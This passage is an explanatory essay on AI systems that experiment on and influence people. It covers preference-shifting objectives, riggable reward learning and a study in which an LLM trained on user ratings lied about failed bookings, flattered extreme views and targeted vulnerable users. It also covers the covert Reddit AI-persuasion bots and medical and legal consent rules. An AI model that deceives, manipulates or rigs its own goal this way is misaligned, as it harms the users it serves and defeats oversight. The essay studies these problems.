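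| Taste used to judge | Day one | Day two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taste the person has that day | 4.75 | 1.00 | 5.75 |
| The original taste on both days | 4.75 | 1.19 | 5.94 |
| The changed taste on both days | 4.19 | 1.00 | 5.19 |

The shift does no harm if we judge each day by the taste the person has that day. If we judge by the original taste, the experiment leaves the room 0.43 degrees off target on day two, which adds $0.43^2$, or about 0.19. If the assistant aimed for the original taste on day two, the first two totals would swap.

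The last row has the lowest total because the probe partly shifted the person's preference towards the setting it tested, and the person then judged the probe by that new preference. An assistant that minimised this total would make a larger change on the first day, 1.32 degrees instead of 0.87.

A gap of 0.19 hardly matters over two days, but the gap can become very large. If the assistant runs one experiment and uses the result for 100 days, the best change is 3.1 degrees, which shifts the person's taste by about 1.6. If that shift is permanent, the total is about 24 when measured by the person's taste each day and 268 when measured by their original taste.

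One reason to use the later taste is that the later person has to live in the room, and it would be odd to keep them uncomfortable out of loyalty to an earlier self who no longer exists. But an experimenter shouldn't get credit for making people like the results, which is a reason to use the earlier taste. Neither answer seems right every time. Most people would side with the later self of someone who has learned to enjoy swimming and the earlier self of someone who has learned to enjoy gambling, even though the arithmetic could be identical in both cases.

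### Eight ways to choose a judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem in general terms. In its model, the preference parameter $\theta$ is part of the state of the world, so the system's actions can change it. $\theta$ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including their beliefs and emotions. The designer then has to choose which value of $\theta$ to use to evaluate each step.

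In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 to him but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will show him conspiracy theories whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that judged every step by the original Bob's preferences would never show him any. No plan is best by both standards, and the same numbers could describe a story in which the influence looks desirable.

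Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
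| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how their preferences develop | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present person, one step ahead | Still favours quick influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Often permits only doing nothing |

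ParetoUD requires every version of the person to find the system's behaviour at least as good as inaction. Among the plans that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Bob's two versions disagree so completely that only inaction passes.

The initial-reward objective can harm a person even though it gives the system nothing to gain by changing that person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

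Training recommender systems on clicks resembles optimising the real-time objective, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it can resemble optimising the initial objective. RLHF for language models resembles optimising the final objective when raters judge a response after reading it, because the response may already have flattered or misled them.

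Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. They prove that influencing the user becomes optimal over a long enough horizon if it raises the average real-time reward in the long run. A short horizon has the opposite problem, because the system plans without accounting for the trust users will later lose in it if it shows them clickbait.

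The same effect can occur with the thermostat. Suppose someone wants the room two degrees warmer, and each day of heating counts as much as 1 unit of discomfort. If the heating stays off, their taste moves halfway towards the room's temperature every day. Their daily discomfort falls from 4 to 1 to 0.25, and the total never exceeds about 5.3. Heating the room counts as 3 units over three days and 30 over thirty. If these are the only two plans, an assistant that counts discomfort as the person feels it will heat the room for a weekend guest but let a permanent resident get used to the cold.

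Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. If doing nothing means leaving the heating off, the resident's change of taste doesn't count as influence. Their definition therefore depends on choosing a sensible baseline, which they acknowledge is difficult in practice.

### Learning processes that an agent can rig

An agent that learns its goal from people may be able to choose what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the parents always agree, the child discovers a fact by asking either of them. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses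 the goal by choosing whom to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent can't shift what it expects to learn. Let $h$ be what has happened so far, $h_n$ a complete history, and $\bar R(h_n)$ the average of the goals that remain possible after that history, weighted by their probabilities. Then the sum

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h, \pi)\,\bar R(h_n)$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$, from every starting point $h$.

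The original thermostat example satisfies this condition, because nothing the assistant does shifts its estimate on average. Once the probe changes the person's taste, an assistant trying to learn the second day's taste no longer satisfies the condition, because each degree of warming raises the taste it expects to find by half a degree.

Riggable learning can lead an agent to do things that are bad by every goal it is considering. Suppose asking the mother lowers the payoff by 1 for both bankers and doctors. The child still asks her, because a banker's payoff of 9 is higher than a doctor's payoff of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to such actions if someone suitably relabels the possible goals.

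An agent may also avoid learning. In one of their simulations, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knew it. As long as it asked neither parent, it gave each career equal weight, so it went for the banker's money without asking. It valued this result at 4.9, although the result was worth −0.1 under the goal it would have learned by asking. The agent couldn't ask and then ignore the answer, because hearing the answer would have changed its goal.

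Even an unriggable process can go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that learns from a coin toss which colour it will play, and that its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, it can reverse how the toss sets its goal, so that the goal will be for its opponent to win. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for either colour, so the process remains unriggable, but the program now only has to lose, which is much easier. To exclude such cases, they define a stricter condition called uninfluenceability, which requires the goal to depend only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can reveal but not alter.

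A designer can make any learning process meet the stricter condition by telling the agent to pursue the goal it would have learned under some fixed default policy. For example, people could tell an agent to maximise the reward they would have written on a note in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent then gains nothing by writing the note itself. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. So a designer who rules out rigging completely has to settle a great deal in advance, which leaves users less room to change their minds.

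### Removing the reason to influence people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tries to remove an agent's incentive to manipulate people's preferences without deciding which preferences are right. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs might be. The agent is then rewarded only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

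To evaluate an action $a$, the designer calculates

$$U(a,\, Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would develop under a default action $\bar a$. A recommender system could still gain by finding articles that suit its users, but its score would treat their tastes as if it had recommended articles at random.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is worth 1 and the short route is worth 10, but someone standing beside a river is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person will stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short route.

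In a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if unintended side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be harmful.

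A path-specific thermostat would have the same problem. It would have no incentive to change anyone's taste and would choose the 0.87-degree probe only for its information, but the probe would still move the taste by 0.43 degrees.

### Language models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' approval produces harmful influence. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. Other language models played the users and gave Llama's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

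Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with even their most extreme views.

The case closest to changing what people want involved simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

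In another version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An assistant has to tell people apart to serve their different preferences, but here the same ability let the model exploit vulnerable users. Because the model targeted so few people, the behaviour is also hard to detect. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

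The attempted remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it raised the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

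These experiments show that the incentive exists and that a model trained with a simple method can learn to act on it. They don't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, because Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable. Five months later, the flattering GPT-4o update, whose training included real users' ratings, made part of the concern more concrete.

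### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever designers do. They propose Constructive Alignment, which aims to control how preferences develop instead of trying to satisfy them as they stand. The state includes the outside world, the person's beliefs about it and several layers of preference, from momentary urges to lasting values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, subject to five constraints.

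- Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers, such as when longer hours to support a family leave no time for it.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person would regret the whole course of events when looking back at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far the system may move someone's preferences.
- Epistemic integrity forbids making the factual errors behind someone's preferences worse.
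- Empowerment favours keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

Bounded influence is a harm limit applied to preferences. If $\theta_t$ is the person's preference at time $t$, $\pi$ the system's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline policy, the measure of influence is

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance. Kanwal and Tran cap $\Delta(t)$ at every step and also cap its sum over time. If the thermostat may move someone's taste by at most a quarter of a degree, it can probe by at most half a degree. That raises the expected two-day total from 5.75 to 6.25, just as a direct half-degree limit on the probe did.

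The formula compares averages, so it can miss changes in a person's taste. If an assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to probe 0.87 degrees up or down, the person's taste moves 0.43 degrees in one direction or the other, but the average stays the same, so the assistant stays under any cap. Comparing the full range of possible tastes under each policy would avoid this.

A more fundamental objection is that treating people's future preferences as something to control permits a system to steer those preferences. Reflective endorsement offers little protection, because the system has already influenced people by the time they look back. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, would endorse what happened to him. Kanwal and Tran also say that intervention may be required when existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. That is plausible for addiction, but someone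 then has to decide which other preferences count as distorted, and a company with a product to sell is a poor choice for that role.

Their best reply is that ignoring influence doesn't prevent it, and that explicit limits at least give outsiders something to criticise. Most of the constraints do restrict steering. The weak point is the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. It need not mean leaving people alone. In education, for instance, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. Suppose a developer believes everyone should sleep at 18 °C and chooses a baseline that gradually cools the room until people prefer that temperature. Under the formula, an assistant that does exactly this counts as having no influence, while one that leaves a person happily at 21 °C may exceed the limit.

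## People as subjects of the experiment

In the two-day thermostat problem, the best probe raises expected discomfort from 4 to 4.75 on day one and lowers it from 4 to 1 on day two. Someone who lives through both days is better off in expectation. But suppose the room is in a hotel and a different guest stays each day. If the guests have the same taste and the assistant knows it, the calculation doesn't change, but now the first guest bears the extra expected discomfort and only the second benefits.

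The first guest fares worse as more people stand to benefit. If 100 guests with the same taste will follow, the best first change is 3.1 degrees. The first guest's expected discomfort then rises to 13.75, while each later guest's falls to 0.1.

A hotel with 39 identical rooms could learn as much by changing the temperature in each by half a degree on the same night. The total added discomfort would still be 9.75, but each guest's share would be only 0.25. A company with millions of users can make each person's share even smaller. The drawback is that the hotel would have experimented on 39 people instead of one.

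### Sharing the burden

Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, raised these questions about AI systems that choose for themselves what to try on users. The paper applies three principles from medical research ethics. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, beneficence means minimising the risk to them, and justice means distributing that risk fairly. Bird and colleagues consider the matter urgent because such systems affect transport and healthcare, which large populations depend on. Dual control comes closest to beneficence, since it minimises a total cost, but the total doesn't show who bears that cost or whether they agreed to it.

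In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) describe exploration as a burden that a system's current user bears for the benefit of future users. They also prove that this burden is sometimes unnecessary. In their model, if the options that users face vary enough, a system that always picks what looks best for the current user learns almost as well as any other.

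When a system has to explore, it may minimise the total loss by experimenting on only one group. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) gives an example in which trying an inferior option causes a loss of 0.5 for someone in group A and 0.7 for someone in group B. Both trials are equally informative, so a system that minimises the total loss experiments almost entirely on group A, and group B benefits from the results while bearing almost none of the loss.

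They then used records of 5,700 patients to calculate how the burden would fall among people taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can do serious harm. They compared how much three racial groups would lose in the long run from getting doses that weren't the best available.

| How the system learns | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total loss |
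|---|---|---|---|---|
| From each group separately | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| From everyone, with the lowest total loss | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| From everyone, with Nash bargaining | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

In the second row, group C bears 90 per cent of the loss and gains little from sharing data with the others. The last row comes from a rule for dividing the gains of cooperation, which maximises

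$$\sum_g \log\big(L_g^{\text{alone}} - L_g\big),$$

where $L_g$ is group $g$'s loss and $L_g^{\text{alone}}$ is what it would lose if the system learned from that group separately. The logarithm makes the rule respond to percentage changes in each group's gain, so a small gain matters more to a group that has gained little. Group C's gain from cooperating more than triples, from 7.6 to 24.6, and the total gain falls by only 0.8 per cent. Group C still bears about two-thirds of the loss, and the rule does nothing to share the burden between early and late patients within a group.

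The designer also has to decide what to share equally. *Signed Exposure* (2026) considers systems that direct attention to people whom that attention may harm. A policy that gave two groups equal exposure left one with 1.47 times the burden of the other. The system could learn to equalise the burden instead with negligible loss, so choosing which to equalise was the harder problem.

### Equipoise

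Doctors have faced this tradeoff for much longer than computer scientists. They owe each patient the best treatment they can give, but a randomised trial assigns treatments by chance. The usual justification is equipoise, meaning the evidence doesn't yet show which treatment is better. *CESAR*, the protocol for a trial of life support in adults with failing lungs, describes equipoise as when clinicians see the potential benefits of a treatment but lack the evidence for an informed choice.

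A patient in such a trial gives up nothing in expectation, whichever treatment they get, but the first hotel guest does give something up. The assistant's best estimate is that this guest wants no change, so it expects a change of 0.87 degrees to make them worse off. Warming and cooling the room are in equipoise with each other, but neither is in equipoise with leaving the temperature alone. An assistant that had to respect equipoise would therefore never probe here, and the total expected discomfort would stay at 8 instead of falling to 5.75.

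Equipoise can also end during a trial, as results come in. Researchers therefore set in advance a stopping rule that specifies how much evidence will end the trial. In some trials, they also use each result to assign more of the later patients to the treatment that is doing better.

### One baby in the control group

The best-known trial of this kind treated newborn babies with severe lung failure. It compared ordinary intensive care with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body while the lungs rest. Statisticians were still arguing about the trial almost 40 years later. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues felt obliged to run a randomised trial but were reluctant to withhold a lifesaving treatment from half the babies (*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, 1985).

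The researchers assign treatments as if drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. For each baby, they draw a ball, give that treatment and put the ball back. If the baby survives on ECMO or dies on ordinary care, they add an ECMO ball. Otherwise they add a ball for ordinary care. Random assignment stops once they have added ten balls of one kind.

The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second had a one in three chance of ordinary care, was assigned to it and died. The odds were then three to one in favour of ECMO, and every later baby received it. In total, 11 babies received ECMO and recovered, including two who arrived after the trial had met its stopping rule.

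Suppose ECMO always worked and ordinary care always failed. In a trial of ten babies, five would die with equal groups, compared with about two on average with the urn.

Because only one baby received ordinary care, the trial gave weak evidence about which treatment was better. If treatment made no difference and exactly one of the 12 babies was going to die, there would be a one in twelve chance that it was the one on ordinary care, ignoring the way the urn changes the odds. Bartlett and colleagues therefore had to rely on past experience, which suggested that ordinary care would save only about 10 per cent of such babies. They later wrote that they should have started with two or three balls of each kind. With three of each, and the same assumptions about the treatments, about three of the first ten babies would have had ordinary care on average.

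Many doctors weren't convinced, and a second trial followed in Boston. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, reports that 6 of 10 babies survived on ordinary care and 9 of 9 on ECMO. The doctors then gave ECMO to 20 more, of whom 19 survived. The Boston babies may have been less ill, but 60 per cent survival on ordinary care is so far above the expected 10 per cent that one control patient was clearly not enough to check that assumption. A review that pooled four trials found survival of 77 per cent with ECMO and 44 per cent without it, according to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*. The first trial correctly identified the better treatment but greatly overstated the difference. It also didn't provide enough evidence on its own, and four more babies died on ordinary care in the second trial.

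The urn had another weakness that matters for any system that learns from quick feedback. A baby counted as a success once the lungs recovered, but three of the 11 who recovered on ECMO died later. One of the three had suffered bleeding in the brain during the treatment.

### Whom the doctors asked

Bartlett and colleagues asked parents for consent only after their baby had been randomly assigned to ECMO. They reasoned that ordinary care needed no special permission, and that asking earlier would force distraught families to make a choice they couldn't fully understand and might blame themselves for if the baby died. The motive was humane, but the parents of the one baby assigned to ordinary care had no say in whether their child entered the trial.

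According to NIH slides, the federal office that protected research subjects reprimanded the hospital over the Boston trial, and critics accused the hospital's review board of making decisions that "rightfully belonged to the parents". The doctors had argued for weeks about whether to tell families more.

The physician Robert Truog argued in 1992 that equipoise is not enough when a treatment may save a life. As *Lessons from ECMO* (2006) summarises his argument, patients don't expect their doctor to weigh a personal view of the best treatment against a trial's benefit to society. Truog also doubted that consent solves the problem, because people in such desperate situations are extremely vulnerable. Worrall (2008), in *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine*, points out that the ethical questions depend on judgements about evidence. Someone who thought the earlier evidence for ECMO was conclusive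 would object to both trials, however carefully the doctors had asked for consent.

### Adaptive trials since then

*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that the controversy over ECMO discouraged response-adaptive designs for about 20 years. Large trials have since used them again, including I-SPY 2, on cancer, and REMAP-CAP, on pneumonia and later COVID-19.

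The results depend heavily on the method. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials with 200 patients, in which one treatment worked 25 per cent of the time and the other 35 per cent. Posterior sampling, the method that helped the online florist escape a pessimistic belief, had about a 14 per cent chance of giving the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one, compared with 7 per cent for a simple coin toss. Several other adaptive methods, including the urn, kept the chance to 1 per cent or less. More patients were still cured on average with posterior sampling than with most of those methods, so a designer has to choose between a higher average number of cures and a lower risk of such an imbalance.

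The interests of patients in a trial can also conflict with those of everyone who will need the treatment later. Methods that do the most for trial patients often produce weaker evidence for treating future patients. The number of future patients plays the same role here as the number of later guests in the hotel.

### Prompts to go for a walk

Experiments on phones are much less dangerous, but they can bother the same person several times a day. HeartSteps was a clinical trial of an app for people with mildly raised blood pressure. *Did we personalize?* (2023) describes its algorithm, which repeatedly chose whether to send each of 91 users a suggestion to be active and learned from their step counts. The algorithm had no choice but to send nothing when a suggestion would have been unethical or infeasible, for example if the user was driving.

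The designers also allowed for the burden of repeated prompts. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a "dosage variable", calculated from the user's history, that helps the algorithm predict the delayed effects of another prompt. Suppose a prompt adds 60 steps today but makes each of the next ten prompts 8 steps less effective. An algorithm that maximized only today's steps would send the prompt, even though it would lower the total by 20 steps.

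When an algorithm's reward is based on steps, the burden of its prompts lowers the reward only if it reduces walking. Someone who finds the prompts maddening but obeys them counts as unharmed. A designer who cared about the annoyance itself would have to measure it separately, perhaps by asking people about it, which would add to the burden.

*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) presents an algorithm that learns when such measurements are worth making. In simulations based on 42 HeartSteps participants, always measuring worked best when it did no harm, and the algorithm came close. When measuring did a little harm and the prompts had a small or medium benefit, the algorithm did significantly better than either always or never measuring. But it could learn how harmful the questions were only by asking them and observing their effects.

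### Experiments that users didn't know about

People who join a clinical trial know they are in one, but Facebook did not tell 689,003 users when it changed their news feeds for a week in January 2012. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another to test whether emotions spread between people online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, a twelfth of the average effect that Wood and colleagues found from asking people about their intentions.

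The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* traces much of the later criticism of online experiments to this study. Hancock studied the hate mail and concluded, in a talk covered by CIO's *Algorithms and experiments make strange bedfellows at SXSW*, that the main problem was probably people's expectations. They thought of Facebook as a platform, and "platforms don't experiment on people". Hancock added that experiments with minimal risk don't always require consent.

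The average risk seems to have been minimal. But Facebook chose users at random, so many of the nearly 700,000 people must already have been depressed. The experiment could have seriously affected a few of them even though the average effect was tiny, and the published averages couldn't show this.

The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit was smaller and involved more deception. Researchers secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a forum of 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*) where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 "deltas", the mark users award to someone who has changed their view. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran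 a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers told the moderators afterwards, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes an email in which the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify doing so. The moderators disagreed and, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's data without experimenting on people who hadn't consented.

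Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, though the lead researcher received a warning. The university later promised to investigate, the researchers decided not to publish, and Reddit considered legal action. The study therefore deceived users without delivering most of its promised benefit. Its purpose was also to change what people thought, and someone who has told a painful story to an invented fellow survivor has grounds for complaint however useful the data were.

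### Objecting to the test but not to the policies

After the Facebook outcry, Michelle Meyer and Christopher Chabris defended running some experiments without consent. On the blog of the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), they gave the example of a chief executive who wonders whether employees would save more for retirement if they received a letter about their colleagues' savings. The executive could send everyone the letter, but would need to send it to only a random half to find out whether it worked. Announcing the test in advance would change how employees behaved and spoil the result.

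In 2019, Meyer and colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants on how people judge such tests. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and can print it on their badges or hang it on the wall. Participants often found either policy acceptable if it applied to everyone, but objected to a trial that randomly assigned patients to one or the other.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn explained objections to companies' experiments more simply, by proposing that each person dislikes a test as much as the part they like least. If 20 per cent of people object to the badges and a different 20 per cent object to the posters, 40 per cent will object to a test that includes both, even if nobody minds testing itself. Heck, Chabris, Watts and Meyer then asked the same people about both policies and the test. Many who approved of both policies still objected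 to the test, so the simpler explanation can't be complete. In 2023, Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis found that the aversion doesn't seem to generalise, so it probably depends a good deal on the scenario and on whom researchers ask.

Meyer and Chabris are right that imposing an untested policy on everyone also gambles with people's welfare, and nobody learns much from it. But their argument works best when both versions are acceptable and there is no good reason to prefer either. It is much weaker for a dual controller's probe, which by the controller's own estimate is worse for the person it is acting on. The argument also assumes that little is at stake. Law in Action's *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans* describes job platforms that covertly varied how they scored freelancers, which changed the workers' ratings and how much work they got.

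Transparency might answer some of the objections. In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub reports that nearly 40 per cent of users value transparency most in social-media experiments, more than any other factor, including the research's purpose and the effect of the intervention.

### What the rules require in late 2026

A university researcher who experiments on people normally needs approval from an ethics board and has to obtain informed consent or justify going without it. Companies don't have to meet the same standards for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* notes that companies sometimes review such tests internally but rarely consider the ethics. A joint project can avoid the university's requirements by having the company run the experiment and the university analyse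 it. University research on AI has gaps too. *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023) looked at papers from two leading conferences and found that, of those that collected new data from people, fewer than one in four gave details of ethical review, consent or pay.

Companies usually rely on their terms of service for consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) treats these as providing "a foundational level of consent" for online studies. That seems generous, since few people read the terms and refusing them usually means giving up the service.

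The EU's AI Act is much stricter about real-world testing of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 61, which has applied since 2 August 2026, people must give informed consent before they take part. The company must first tell them the test's purpose, its duration and any inconvenience it may cause. They can refuse, or withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or suffering for it. The company must also explain how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded, and give them a dated copy of their consent.

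These rules originally covered systems for listed uses such as hiring and education. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments adopted on 8 July, extended real-world testing to AI in regulated products. For another group of products, including vehicles, the EU AI Act's *Article 60a* lets each member state decide whether to allow testing and requires those that do to adopt a framework for it. The new testing provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

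The consent rules still don't cover most systems that learn by trying things on users, because they apply to testing before a high-risk system goes on the market. A company needs consent to try out a hiring tool on 200 applicants before launch, but Article 61 normally doesn't require consent to give millions of people different versions of a chatbot the company already sells. The EU's data-protection law applies in both cases, but consent is only one of its legal grounds for using personal data. The AI Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, which would cover only the worst experiments. The A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update would probably have needed no specific consent, and the opt-in testing phase that OpenAI promised afterwards was a voluntary step.

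### What a controller can and can't take into account

Several of these requirements translate easily into the mathematics of dual control.

| Requirement | How a designer could build it in |
|---|---|
| Count the burden of repeated probes | Add a cost that rises with each probe and fades over time |
| Share the burden fairly | Cap each person's share, or use the Nash bargaining rule |
| Respect equipoise | Choose only among actions that the current belief rates equally good |
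| Stop when the answer is clear | End all probing once the evidence passes a threshold set in advance |
| Leave people alone at certain times | Remove the probe from the list of possible actions |

Consent is different because no penalty can represent it properly. In the hotel example, the 3.1-degree probe increases the first guest's loss by 9.75 and reduces the next 100 guests' total loss by 390. If the first guest refuses and the designer has set a penalty of 50 for ignoring a refusal, the assistant will still run the probe. A higher penalty only raises the number of later guests needed to outweigh it.

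The designer can do better by recording whether each person has agreed to probes and allowing them only on those who have. For everyone else, the assistant acts on its best estimate and learns only incidentally. This rule is simple to program, but the assistant must not record someone as having agreed because it predicts they would. Even if it is 95 per cent sure that a guest would agree to a colder night, and is right, the guest hasn't agreed, and asking is meant to let the guest decide.

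Asking for consent is also an action, and getting consent lets the assistant probe, which improves its later results. If an assistant that plans ahead can choose how and when to ask, it therefore has a reason to ask when people are tired or in a hurry, or in whatever words most often get a yes. The designer can remove this incentive by fixing the wording and timing of the request so that the assistant cannot optimise either.

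Real consent makes learning slower and less even across guests. If half the guests refuse, the hotel needs 78 rooms instead of 39 to learn as much from half-degree changes. Those who refuse also benefit from what the assistant learns through the others' discomfort. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows that someone who can watch others explore may escape nearly all of the burden of exploring. The hotel could discourage this by giving better rooms to those who agree, but a large enough reward becomes a penalty for refusing. And if people who feel the cold refuse more often, the assistant will learn mainly from people who don't feel it.

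Some people become subjects of an experiment without getting the chance to refuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares the risks of exploration with those of releasing an untested system in public, and cites the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was not a customer and had not signed anything. A city can license such tests, limit where they take place and stop them after an accident. This gives residents some collective control, but it is not consent from each person who crosses the road.
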